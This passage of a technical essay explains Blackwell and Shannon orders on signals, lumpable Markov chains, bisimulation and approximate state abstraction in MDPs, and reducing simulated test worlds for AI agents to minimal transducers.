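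The effect doesn't depend on these exact numbers. Suppose the fault alarm goes off with probability q when the belt is loose and 2/3 − q when the machine is sound. The alarm then gives the same evidence about the shaft for every q from 0 to 2/3, but it yields 5/8 − 3q/8 in the choice between repairs. This equals the shaft alarm's 1/2 at q = 1/3 and is lower at any higher q.

### Changing the input instead of the output

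None of this contradicts Blackwell's theorem. The fault alarm would be at least as useful in every decision only if the shaft alarm were a garbling of it. A clerk who heard only the fault alarm would then have to reproduce the shaft alarm's behaviour in all three states:

- On a sound machine the fault alarm is always silent, so the clerk must turn silence into "silent" with probability 2/3.
- On a machine with a cracked shaft the fault alarm always sounds, so the clerk must never turn a sounding alarm into "silent".
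- On a machine with a loose belt, the clerk would therefore write "silent" with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The shaft alarm is silent there with probability 2/3.

So no such garbling exists. The fault alarm is not a garbling of the shaft alarm either, because no processing of the shaft alarm's output can distinguish a sound machine from one with a loose belt. The Blackwell order therefore does not rank the two alarms.

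However, pre-garbling, which means altering the state before the sensor reads it, can turn the fault alarm into the shaft alarm. Suppose a helper checks the shaft. If it is intact, the helper tosses a fair coin to choose between a fault-free machine and one with a loose belt, and puts the chosen machine in front of the fault alarm. If the shaft is cracked, the helper leaves the original machine in place. The fault alarm now sounds with probability 1/3 whenever the original shaft is intact, just as the shaft alarm does. The helper has kept f(S) and replaced the rest of the state with random detail.

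In matrix form, this is K₁ = K₂N, where K₁ is the shaft alarm's channel, K₂ is the fault alarm's, and N contains the helper's probabilities. The theorem's guarantee covers only garblings, which multiply K₂ on the left to give GK₂. An operator who has only the fault alarm can garble its report but can't do the helper's job, because that requires knowing whether the shaft is cracked.

Pre-garbling does not always lose detail. Swapping "sound" and "faulty" at the input of the strict sensor described earlier turns it into the lenient one, apart from the labels on its reports. Whether the swap helps depends on the stakes.

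Claude Shannon proposed an order that ranks one channel below another, K, if it can be written as GKN, where G and N are changes at the two ends of K. Lämmel and Shikhman (2019), in *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making*, looked for a restricted set of decisions in which this order would match usefulness, as Blackwell's order does for all decisions. They prove that no such set exists for channels with two states and two signals. If the two states are equally likely and identifying either one is equally valuable, changes at both ends can't make a channel more useful. But one channel can be at least as useful as another in all decisions of this kind without ranking above it in Shannon's order.

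Applying the same pre-garbling to both sensors preserves their ranking. If sensor L ranks below sensor K because L = GK, then pre-garbling both with N gives LN = GKN, so LN is still a garbling of KN.

### A simulated signal that beats the real one

Rauh and colleagues draw two general results from the example. Their Proposition 2 is that three things can hold at once:

- Signal X1 is independent of the detailed state S once f(S) is known.
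- Signal X2 ranks strictly above X1 as a source of information about f(S).
- Some decision about S still favours X1.

The two alarms are equally good evidence about the shaft, so making the second condition strict requires a small change. Suppose a clerk copies the shaft alarm's report into a logbook and makes an error 10% of the time. The logbook is strictly worse evidence about the shaft than the fault alarm. An operator who follows the logbook still gets 0.4625 from the choice of repair, while one who follows the fault alarm gets 0.375.

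If we record only f(S), we can simulate a signal X by drawing from the probabilities of X given f(S). By Proposition 3, this simulated copy need not rank below X in the Blackwell order, so it can be more useful than X for some decision. The shaft alarm is such a copy of the fault alarm.

Rauh and colleagues mention brain imaging as a possible application. In brain imaging, an MRI signal serves as a proxy for neural activity that is hard to measure directly. In principle, features simulated from the MRI signal could classify brain states better than the neural activity itself.

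When this happens, f(S) is more useful for the decision than the real signal. The copy is a garbling of f(S), so f(S) is at least as useful as the copy, which is more useful than the real signal. An operator who could see whether the shaft is cracked would get 5/8, more than with either alarm. The effect therefore matters only when the agent can't use f(S) directly, for instance because f(S) is too large.

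Hearing both alarms would also yield 5/8. In this joint distribution they sound together exactly when the shaft is cracked, so the pair reveals f(S).

### A fault alarm that never errs

The same trouble can arise when the fault alarm, X2, has no noise, as in another example from the same paper. The three states are equally likely. The fault alarm always sounds when there is a fault of either kind and is silent otherwise. The shaft alarm always sounds when the shaft is cracked and sounds half the time when it is intact. The two alarms are again identical as evidence about the shaft.

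The decision is whether to tighten the belt or do nothing. Tightening has a payoff of 1 if the belt is loose, 0 if the machine is sound and -1 if the shaft is cracked, perhaps because it strains the shaft. Doing nothing always has a payoff of 0.

If the fault alarm is silent, the machine has no fault and there is nothing to gain. If it sounds, a loose belt and a cracked shaft are equally likely, and tightening the belt yields 0 on average. The fault alarm is therefore worth nothing. When the shaft alarm is silent, which happens a third of the time, the shaft is certainly intact and the belt is loose with probability 1/2. Tightening the belt then yields 1/2 on average, so the shaft alarm is worth 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

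Here the fault alarm carries about 0.92 bits of information and the shaft alarm about 0.25. The fault alarm also coarse-grains the state, but it merges a loose belt with a cracked shaft, the two states that require different actions.

### More bits under every distribution

These comparisons of bits use one probability distribution over the states. In the 1970s, Körner and Marton introduced a stronger comparison, in which one channel is more capable than another if it carries at least as much mutual information under every distribution. Even a more capable channel can be less useful for some decisions, as Gomes and Figueiredo (2023) also note in *Orders between channels and implications for partial information decomposition*.

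Rauh and colleagues mistakenly present their example as an instance of this. Their proof relies on both alarms giving the same evidence about the shaft, which is true only when a sound machine and a loose belt are equally likely. Suppose the operator already knows that the machine has a fault, with even odds between a loose belt and a cracked shaft. The shaft alarm then carries about 0.46 bits and the fault alarm about 0.19, so the fault alarm is not more capable. The mistake does not affect the expected utility calculations.

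A result in Nair (2009), *Capacity regions of two new classes of 2-receiver broadcast channels*, gives a correct example. The earlier soundness sensor errs 10% of the time. A sensor that never errs but shows a blank 40% of the time is more capable. At even odds, for example, it carries 0.60 bits, while the soundness sensor carries 0.53.

But in the earlier decision, where running the machine yields 1 if it is sound and −2 if it is faulty, the blank-prone sensor is worth 0.30 and the 10% sensor is worth 0.35. The blank-prone sensor is worth less because the operator must stop the machine at every blank. If running a faulty machine yields −20 instead, the ranking reverses. The blank-prone sensor is still worth 0.30, but the 10% sensor is worth 0 because the operator can no longer trust it enough to run the machine.

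Nair's result also gives the limits of the effect. If the blank-prone sensor blanks at most 20% of the time, the sensor with 10% errors is a garbling of it, since replacing each blank with a coin toss produces at most 10% errors. Between 20% and about 47% blanks, the blank-prone sensor is more capable but doesn't rank higher in the Blackwell order. Above about 47%, neither sensor is more capable than the other.

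Unless the other sensor shows only blanks, the 10% sensor carries fewer bits when one state is almost certain, so it can never be the more capable of the two. *A Quantitative Version of More Capable Channel Comparison* (Kougang-Yombi and Hązła, 2024) measures this shortfall. If the two sensors carry equal bits when both states are equally likely, the 10% sensor carries at most 0.04 bits fewer than the other under any other distribution.

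*On extractable shared information* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) describes a measure called unique information, which is zero exactly when one signal is a garbling of another. In the repair example, neither alarm has unique information about the shaft, but each has some about the machine's full state.

### When equal evidence about a cell is enough

The two alarms have the same detection rate and the same rate of false alarms for a cracked shaft, so a designer who tested only for cracks could wrongly treat them as interchangeable. Two signals that are equally informative about a coarse variable can still differ in usefulness when the utility also depends on distinctions inside that variable's cells.

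Rauh and colleagues say that knowing f(S) is enough to get the highest possible utility in every state. This seems to conflict with the rule, because if the decision requires only f(S), two signals that give the same evidence about f(S) should presumably be equally good for it.

The remark is correct for an operator who knows f(S). Tightening the belt is a best choice in both states where the shaft is intact, so merging them has a decision loss of 0. But the advantage of tightening the belt over replacing the shaft is 1 if the belt is loose and 0 if the machine is sound. An operator who is unsure about the shaft has to consider how likely each cell is and how much the choice matters there. If the shaft is intact, how much it matters depends on how likely the belt is to be loose. The fault alarm changes that probability, because if it goes off and the shaft is intact, the belt must be loose.

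Two signals with the same evidence about f(S) are equally useful if the difference in utility between any two actions is constant within each cell. The utility then has the form

u(a,s) = v(a, f(s)) + w(s).

The term w(s) does not depend on the action, so its average is the same whichever signal the agent uses. The rest depends on the state only through f(s). In the repair example, this condition would hold if tightening the belt also yielded 1 on a sound machine. Both alarms would then yield 3/4.

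The signals are also equally useful if neither changes the relative probabilities of the states inside a cell. The shaft alarm leaves these probabilities unchanged, but the fault alarm does not. A designer comparing two detectors with equal error rates therefore needs to know which detailed states the errors occur in and how much harm they do there.

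## Merging the states of a small Markov chain

The decisions about the machine were single choices. An agent that acts over many steps also needs a coarse model that predicts the next coarse state. The simplest case is a Markov chain, which is an MDP without actions or rewards. Here is one with three states:

| From | To a1 | To a2 | To b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| a2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
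| b | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose an observer merges a1 and a2 into a cell A. The chain moves to b with probability 0.3 from either state, so it stays in A with probability 0.7. From b it moves to A with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The merged chain has two states:

| From | To A | To b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These predictions are exact. A longer memory of the chain's past could help the observer guess whether the state is a1 or a2, but the chance of moving to b is the same from both.

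Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, a textbook that first appeared in 1960, call a chain lumpable for a given set of cells if the merged process is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities however the original chain starts. They prove that this is true if and only if, for every two cells C and D, all states in C have the same total probability of moving into D:

Σ_{t in D} P(t|s) = Σ_{t in D} P(t|s′) for all s and s′ in C

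The condition is necessary because the chain might start with certainty in either s or s′, and the merged chain must give the same probability of moving into D in both cases. It is sufficient because, if every state in C has the same probability of moving into D, any mix of those states has that probability too.

Their example is the weather in the Land of Oz, which never has two nice days in a row. A nice day follows either a rainy day or a snowy day with probability 1/4, so rain and snow can merge into "bad weather". Nice days and snowy days can't merge, because rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 and a snowy day with probability 1/4. The merged chain also gives correct waiting times. Whether it is raining or snowing, the next nice day is four days away on average.

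### When the past matters

If the a2 row of the first table were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 instead, the chance of moving to b would be 0.3 from a1 and 0.6 from a2, so the merge would fail the test.

When the chain enters A from b, it lands in a1 with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and in a2 with probability 0.2. Its chance of moving back to b on the next step is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. If it stays in A instead, the probability of a2 rises to about 0.34, and the chance of moving to b rises with it:

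| Steps since the chain left b | Probability of a2 | Chance of moving to b next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Many | 0.42 | 0.43 |

A two-state Markov model can hold only one of these numbers. Fitting it to a long record of the chain gives the average, about 0.393, which is too high just after an arrival and too low later. Suppose a ticket costs 0.38 and pays 1 if the next state is b. Someone relying on the model would buy the ticket whenever the chain is in A, but just after an arrival it is worth only 0.36, so buying it then loses 0.02 on average.

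One remedy is to let the transition probabilities depend on the previous coarse state as well as the current one, as *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) does. The paper considers an agent that moves between regions of a grid, where the chance of reaching the next region depends on where the agent entered the current one. In the three-state chain, this gives a probability of 0.36 when the chain has just arrived in A from b, and about 0.41 on average when it was already in A at the previous step. The second figure is never off by more than about 0.013.

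Merging can also work if the chain's past never changes the relative probabilities of the states inside the cell. Suppose the rows for a1 and a2 are 0.56, 0.14, 0.30 and 0.32, 0.08, 0.60. The two states have different chances of moving to b, but whenever the chain enters A or stays there, it lands in a1 with probability 0.8 and in a2 with probability 0.2. If the chain starts in b, its chance of moving from A to b is therefore always 0.36. Kemeny and Snell call such a chain weakly lumpable, because the result depends on where the chain starts. If it started in a2, for example, its chance of moving to b on the first step would be 0.6.

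This is the same condition on the mix as in the two-act example, except that it concerns the past instead of the act. It can fail when an agent chooses a new action, because that action may change the mix.

### Why lumpability protects no decision

Merging all the states into one cell always passes Kemeny and Snell's test for lumpability, because every state moves into that cell with probability 1. The merged chain predicts only that the state will be in that cell, which is always true. The agent learns nothing from this prediction, so lumpability alone doesn't guarantee that a merged chain keeps the information the agent needs for its decisions.

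Less extreme merges can have the same fault. Kemeny and Snell describe a random walk that models a gambler who bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin and stops at 0 or 4 dollars. The chain stays Markov if we merge 0 with 4 and 1 with 3. The merged chain correctly predicts that the game lasts four more tosses on average from 2 dollars, and three from 1 or 3 dollars. That is enough for a casino manager deciding when the table will be free, but not for a gambler who wants to know whether the game will end at 0 or 4 dollars, because the merged chain treats those outcomes as the same state.

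Rewards can also depend on details that do not affect the merged chain's transitions. In the original three-state chain, where merging a1 and a2 works, suppose the reward is 1 in a1 and 0 in a2. The expected reward in A is 0.8 just after the chain arrives from b. If the chain stays in A, the expected reward falls to 0.6 a step later and then towards 1/3. The merged chain's transition probabilities are still exact, but no single reward for A is correct.

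### Bisimulation

To protect decisions, the condition has to include actions and rewards. A bisimulation merges two states s and s′ only if, for every action a and every cell D,

R(s,a) = R(s′,a) and P(D|s,a) = P(D|s′,a).

Here R is the expected reward and P(D|s,a) is the probability of landing in cell D. The second equation is Kemeny and Snell's condition, applied to each action separately. Merging all the states into one cell now satisfies the equations only if each action has the same expected reward in every state. The merge is then harmless, because the action with the highest expected reward is the best choice in every state.

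To find the coarsest bisimulation, one first groups states that have the same reward for every action. One then splits any group whose states differ in their chances of reaching some group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting.

We can turn the original three-state chain into a decision problem by making each step in A pay 1 and each step in b pay 0. In A, the agent can either wait, which leaves the transitions as they are, or guard, which costs 0.2 and cuts the chance of moving to b from 0.3 to 0.1 in both a1 and a2. In b the two actions do the same thing. Merging a1 and a2 is then a bisimulation. At a discount factor of 0.9, the values in the coarse model under the policy of always guarding solve two equations:

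V(A) = 0.8 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(A) + 0.1 V(b)]

V(b) = 0.9 × [0.5 V(A) + 0.5 V(b)]

The solution is V(A) = 6.875 and V(b) = 5.625. Waiting once and guarding afterwards would yield 6.85 from A, so guarding is better. The detailed model has the same values, and guarding is the best choice in both a1 and a2.

The reason is easiest to see in value iteration, the standard method for calculating optimal values. It starts by giving every state a value of 0 and then repeats this update:

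V_new(s) = max_a [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_D P(D|s,a) V_old(D) ]

At the start, all states in a cell have the same value. Each update keeps these values equal, because two states in the same cell have the same rewards and the same chances of reaching each cell. The update on coarse states therefore gives the same values as the update on detailed states. Since γ is below 1, both converge to the optimal values, so a policy that is optimal in the coarse model is also optimal in the detailed one.

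The definition of a bisimulation does not include the discount factor, so the same merge works for every discount factor. It also works for any other goal whose rewards are constant within each cell. The agent can therefore reuse its coarse model for all these goals, much as a sufficient summary works for every decision about a given set of states.

### Preserving less than the full model

An agent with one fixed goal may be able to merge more. In 2006 the computer scientists Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman arranged the merging rules in the literature into a hierarchy. It uses action values: Q^π(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards, and Q*(s,a) is the value if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each rule guarantees for planning and for Q-learning,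 an algorithm that estimates action values from experience:

| Merged states must share | Is the coarse model's best policy optimal? | What Q-learning on the coarse states does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each cell (bisimulation) | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The optimal value of every action | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
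| The best action and its value | Yes | May never settle, but its values still point to optimal actions |
| The best action | Not always | Can settle on a worse policy |

Each rule in the table allows every merge that the rule above it allows, and possibly more. ("Every policy" has to mean every policy that treats merged states alike, because bisimilar states can differ in value under a policy that reacts to irrelevant detail.)

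One argument covers planning under the first four rules. A coarse model that averages over the states in a cell gives action a the value

Σ_{s in c} w(s) Q*(s,a),

where the weights w(s) add up to 1 and each next cell has its true optimal value. Under these rules, all states in a cell have the same optimal value and share a best action. The average for that action is the cell's optimal value. Any other action is worth at most this much in each state, so its average is no higher. The true optimal values therefore solve the coarse model's equations, whatever the weights are.

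The third rule allows merges that are not bisimulations. Suppose two hallways each have one door. The first hallway leads to a room that gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. The second leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, the second room is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the same as the first. Each hallway is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

A bisimulation can't merge the rooms, because one pays 10 and the other pays 1. So it can't merge the hallways either, since they lead to different cells. But the optimal action values are equal, so the third rule merges both pairs. With equal weights, the merged room pays 5.5 and ends the task half the time. Its value v satisfies v = 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × v, which gives v = 10. The value is correct, although no real room pays 5.5. (Value equivalence, a condition for learned models, likewise asks for correct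 value updates and not for correct predictions.)

This merge works for one goal and one discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.5 the rooms are worth 10 and 2, so an agent choosing between them would need to tell them apart.

The fourth rule can ignore details that affect only the worse actions. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent can also change a colour, which never helps and carries a penalty that depends on the current colour. The third rule still has to keep the colour because it affects the value of changing it, while the fourth rule keeps only the agent's position.

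The fifth rule goes further and keeps only the horizontal coordinate, and planning with the resulting model gives a suboptimal policy. A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to a vault or right to a cupboard. Each room has a box, and opening it is the best action in both rooms, but the vault's box gives a reward of 10 and the cupboard's gives 1. Going right also gives an immediate reward of 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, going left is worth 9 and going right is worth 1.4. If the agent merges the two rooms, left and right lead to the same cell, so it goes right for the extra 0.5, and the decision loss is 7.6.

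Abel nevertheless lists a value loss of zero for the fifth rule, because he measures the value loss of the best policy that can be expressed in the coarse states. Here that policy is "go left, then open the box".

### States that are nearly equal

An agent can merge little under exact rules if no two situations are exactly alike. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) therefore study four kinds of merge that require similarity instead of equality. One requires optimal action values to differ by at most ε, and another requires the same of rewards and transition probabilities. The other two compare action values after converting them to either shares of their total or the probabilities with which a partly random agent would choose each action. In all four cases, the loss in value from merging has an upper bound that shrinks to zero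 as ε does.

For merges based on optimal action values, with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

Each step of planning with the coarse model can add an error of up to ε, and a fraction γ of the previous error carries over. The total error in the coarse action values is therefore at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ). An agent whose estimates are off by this much can pick an action that is worse than the best one by twice that error. It can repeat this mistake at every step, which multiplies the loss by another 1/(1 − γ).

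In a single choice, utilities that differ by at most ε within a cell cost at most ε. Over many steps, the discount factor matters a great deal:

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Bound on the loss at ε = 0.001 | ε at which the bound becomes useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.0005 |

The bound becomes useless when it reaches the highest possible value, since no policy can lose more than that.

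Merging by similar rewards and transitions has a bound of the same sort. Suppose that, for any two states in a cell, rewards differ by at most ε_R and the differences in the chances of reaching each cell add up to at most ε_P. Then

loss ≤ 2ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_P / (1 − γ)².

An error in the transition probabilities costs more than an error in the reward. It can send the agent to a cell that is worse by up to 1/(1 − γ), while a wrong reward counts once. If each probability can be off by ε, then ε_P can be as large as ε times the number of cells, so this guarantee weakens as the coarse model grows. (Abel reports that other researchers found a mistake in his team's original proof for this kind of merge, and improved the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in correcting it.)

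In the problem of waiting or guarding, suppose that waiting in a2 leads to b with probability 0.31 instead of 0.30. Then ε_P is 0.02, because the probability of staying in A also changes by 0.01. At a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the loss is 1.8 and the highest possible value is 10. At 0.99, the bound is 198 and the highest possible value is 100. The actual loss is zero in both cases, because guarding is still the best choice. A large bound is therefore not evidence that a merge is harmful, although a small one can show that little is lost.

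Similarity, unlike equality, is not transitive. If three states have values of 0, 0.08 and 0.16, the first two are within 0.1 of each other and so are the last two, but the first and last are not, so the agent has to choose which pair to merge. Abel solves this by rounding each action value up to a multiple of some step size and merging states whose rounded values agree. This is much easier to compute, but it can produce up to 2^k times as many cells, where k is the number of actions.

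Abel also tested such merges on learning agents. In one set of tasks, an agent had to find a goal in a four-room building, and Abel added an action that repainted the floor in a random colour. Merging states with similar action values removed much of the useless colour information, and the agents learned faster. In a version without colours, the merges reduced about 200 states to about 150 and made almost no difference. Merging each room into a single state ruined learning, even though it seems like a natural way to summarise the building.

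A bisimulation metric turns the yes-or-no test for bisimulation into a distance between states:

d(s,t) = max_a [ |R(s,a) − R(t,a)| + γ W_d(P(·|s,a), P(·|t,a)) ]

W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of transition probabilities. It is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one set into the other. The distance d between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and their optimal values never differ by more than d. Researchers also train neural networks to estimate such distances.

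However, the distance can be much larger than the difference in value. For example, the room with the single prize of 10 and the room that gives 1 forever have equal values, but their immediate rewards differ by 9. The first room then leads to an end state that gives no reward, which is at a distance of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from the second room. The distance between the two rooms is therefore 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18.

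### A learner that never finds the reward

So far the agent has built its coarse model from the detailed one. A learner usually has no detailed model and has to estimate the coarse one from experience. Abel proves that this can go wrong even when the merge looks harmless.

His proof uses the learning algorithm R-Max, which encourages exploration by assuming that any action tried fewer than m times in a state leads to the highest possible reward. After m tries, it uses its own estimates instead. Without merging, the number of steps on which R-Max does noticeably worse than an optimal agent is, with high probability, below a bound that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

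Abel's example is a row of three states, s0, s1 and s2. The agent starts in s0 and can go left, go right or loop, which means staying in the same state. Going left in s0 also leaves the agent there. Looping gives the highest reward in s2 and only 0.001 in s0 or s1. The discount factor is 0.95.

On a scale where the best possible value is 1, going right is worth about 0.90 in s0 and 0.95 in s1. The value of any other action also differs by at most 0.05 between the two states, so a rule with ε = 0.1 can merge them. The merge has no decision loss by Abel's measure, since going right in the merged cell and looping in s2 is an optimal policy.

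Now suppose R-Max breaks ties by trying the actions in a fixed order: left, right, loop. It sees only the merged cell, and this is what happens:

1. It goes left in s0 and stays there.
2. It goes right and arrives in s1.
3. It loops in s1 and gets the tiny reward.
4. It goes left and returns to s0, then goes right to s1 again, and so on.

The agent never goes right from s1, so it never reaches s2. After m tries of each action, its model assigns zero probability to leaving the merged cell by going right. Looping has the highest reward it has seen, so it loops forever, and every further step is a mistake. In a simulation of 50 runs, R-Max with merged states never learned anything close to a good policy.

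As in the two-act example, the problem is the mix of states inside the cell. The agent was in s0 every time it tried going right. A coarse model with fixed, equal weights would give going right a 50% chance of reaching s2, and an agent planning with that model would go right. Abel proves more generally that learning from merged observations can differ from learning in a coarse MDP with fixed weights, because the mix changes with the learner's policy.

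This would not matter if the action values were exactly equal, since the average of equal numbers is the same for any mix. But the values differ by almost 0.05, and the first part of the earlier bound allows the coarse values to be off by 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, which is the whole range of values, so the full bound on the loss is useless here. When the discount factor is close to 1, being one step nearer to the reward adds very little value, so a rule that merges states of similar value can merge the states that lead to the reward.

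The failure depends on the order in which R-Max tries the actions. If R-Max broke ties at random and m were large, it would almost certainly go right from s1 at some point and discover s2.

Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*, study the same difficulty in the proofs behind such algorithms. These proofs usually assume that the samples of an action's results are independent. When states are merged, the samples may be dependent, because earlier results affect which detailed state the agent is in when it next tries the action. An exact bisimulation avoids the problem, since every state in a cell has the same chances of moving to each cell. For merges of states with similar rewards and transitions, Starre and colleagues use statistical methods that allow for dependent samples to prove a guarantee for a version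 of R-Max. Abel's merge does not meet this condition, because s0 and s1 are similar in value but going right always leads from s1 to s2 and never from s0 to s2.

### Soft coarse-grainings

The merges so far assign each state to exactly one coarse state. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses soft coarse-grainings, which assign states to coarse states probabilistically. A soft coarse-graining is a garbling of the state, so the added noise can't make the summary more useful for any decision, but it lets the agent adjust the amount of detail continuously.

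The method also merges actions, and the correct action can differ between merged states. In Rosas's example of walking, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left one is on the ground, and the left leg when the right one is. An ordinary bisimulation compares "move the right leg" in one position with "move the right leg" in the other, so it misses the symmetry.

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, studies how much error one must accept to describe something in fewer bits. Rosas chooses the soft coarse-graining that minimises

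(bits about the state) + λ × (bits about the action) + β × (distortion).

The bits are the mutual information between the detailed description and the coarse one, and they measure only the size of the coarse description. Distortion represents how much the coarse model harms the agent's plans. It is the average distance, under a version of the bisimulation metric, between a detailed state-action pair and the pair that represents it in the coarse model. A larger β gives a finer description.

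Rosas proves that the error in the values calculated with the coarse model is limited by

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error is how much the coarse values would still change if the agent did one more planning step. The abstraction error measures the largest distance between a state and its representative. This suggests that the agent should plan with a coarse model until the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, then add detail by increasing β. Once the two errors are equal, even perfect planning with the same coarse model could only halve the bound.

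He tested the rule on three standard problems. Four Rooms is a navigation task, in Taxi the agent picks up and drops off a passenger, and in DoorKey it has to fetch a key before it can open a door. The table gives the share of state–action pairs that each method kept. For the soft method, this is an effective number that Rosas calculates from the bits, at the first point where the agent's policy performed optimally:

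| Problem | Pairs in the full model | Exact bisimulation | Exact merging with relabelled actions | Soft coarse-graining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Exact bisimulation found nothing to merge in any of the environments. The comparison somewhat favours the soft method, because it only had to produce an optimal policy, while the exact methods preserve all the optimal values. Most of the savings in Four Rooms came from merging states. In Taxi, most came from merging actions, because picking up and dropping off matter only in a few situations.

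In a fourth problem, the agent looks after a ring of computers and can reboot one at a time. A computer is more likely to fail if its neighbours are down. A ring of N computers has 2^N states. As Rosas increased N from 2 to 7, the agent needed a smaller share of the full description to reach 99% of the best performance. The coarse states mostly recorded local patterns, such as which groups of three neighbouring computers had failed.

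The bound depends on the worst state, but the method minimises an average, which leaves a gap in the guarantee. A state that the agent rarely visits adds little to the average, so the method may represent it badly even if a mistake there would be very harmful. Rosas gives conditions under which the average also limits the worst case. The method also needs the distances between states before it can merge them. The test problems were small enough to list every state, but in a larger problem an agent would have to estimate the distances from experience, which Rosas leaves to future work.

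## Shrinking a simulated world used to test an AI agent

A tester can run an AI agent in a simulated world to see how it behaves before anyone deploys it. Detailed simulations take a lot of computation, so the tester has a reason to coarse-grain them, but may not know the agent's goals or how capable it is. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, therefore look for the smallest simulated world that no agent, however capable, could distinguish from the full one.

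### Interfaces and transducers

The agent acts on the world and gets back outcomes, which can include observations and rewards. An interface gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. An outcome can depend on past and present actions but not on future ones.

In a small version of an example from the paper, a robot has a shuffled deck of two red and two black cards and can see only their colours. It can "turn", by looking at the top card and moving it to the bottom, or shuffle the deck, which shows it nothing. One entry in this interface is the probability that two turns show two red cards, which is 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/6.

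The full list of entries is endless, so the tester needs something that generates them. A transducer does this with a set of memory states, a probability of starting in each, and a rule κ(y,s′|a,s), which gives the probability that action a in state s produces outcome y and leads to state s′. The probability of a sequence of outcomes is then

p(y₀…y_t | a₀…a_t) = Σ p(s₀) κ(y₀,s₁|a₀,s₀) … κ(y_t,s_{t+1}|a_t,s_t),

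where the sum runs over all sequences of states.

Two transducers with the same interface are interchangeable for testing. An agent with policy π produces a given record of actions and outcomes with probability

[ π(a₀) π(a₁|a₀,y₀) … π(a_t|a₀,y₀,…,y_{t−1}) ] × p(y₀…y_t | a₀…a_t).

The part in brackets depends only on the agent, and the rest depends only on the interface. Every agent therefore produces the same records with the same probabilities in both worlds. Its expected utility is also the same in both worlds for any goal defined on those records, so the decision loss is zero for all such goals.

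### Merging the states of the deck

The obvious transducer for the deck tracks the order of the four cards and has 24 states. The tester can shrink it by bisimulation, with outcomes in place of rewards: two states merge if every action gives them the same probability of each combination of outcome and next cell. (The definition printed in the paper compares outcomes and next cells separately, which could wrongly merge two states that pair them differently.)

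Merging orders with the same pattern of colours leaves six states. No smaller model works, because after four turns the robot knows the pattern, and each pattern fixes a different sequence of colours. A state can produce only one sequence with certainty, so each sequence needs its own state. The reduction grows quickly with the size of the deck. Thirteen cards have over six billion orders, but only 1,716 colour patterns if seven are red.

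### When merging stops short

Merging does not always find the smallest model. Suppose the robot instead receives envelopes, one at a time. Each holds a left and a right card, and has a mark on the outside:

| Mark | Cards inside | Chance that the left card is red | Chance that the right card is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both red | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Left red, right black | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Left black, right red | 0 | 1 |
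| 4 | Both black | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Both red or both black, with equal chances | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robot draws one card and then gets a new envelope with a random mark. Each outcome consists of the card's colour and the new mark. The first envelope always has mark 1.

If a transducer's states are the five marks, the tester can't merge any of them, because no two rows are equal. But a transducer whose states are the cards inside needs only four states. When mark 5 comes up, it selects "both red" or "both black" at random, with equal probability. So the model that merging produces depends on which model the tester starts with.

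Row 5 is the average of rows 1 and 4, so a mixture of states 1 and 4 can replace state 5. Bisimulation can't make this reduction because it merges only states with equal rows. Row 4 also equals row 2 plus row 3 minus row 1. If we include the chances of black, only three of the five rows are linearly independent.

Rosas and colleagues call this number the canonical dimension of the transducer. In general, each row lists the probabilities of all sequences of outcomes from one starting state. The paper states that if the dimension equals the number of states, no smaller transducer has the same interface. This also requires that the agent's possible histories lead to enough different mixtures of states. Otherwise, a state that the world never enters would count towards the dimension, although deleting it changes nothing.

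### Negative "probabilities"

A model of the envelopes can have just three states if it may use negative weights. It keeps the states for marks 1, 2 and 3, and represents mark 4 by giving weights of 1 to states 2 and 3 and −1 to state 1. The chance that the left card is red is then 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 − 1 × 1 = 0, which is correct, and the same method works for the right card. With ordinary probabilities, three states are too few because each of marks 1 to 4 makes a different pair of colours certain.

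Standard linear algebra can always reduce a finite transducer in this way when its canonical dimension is smaller than its number of states, but Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest transducer that uses ordinary probabilities.

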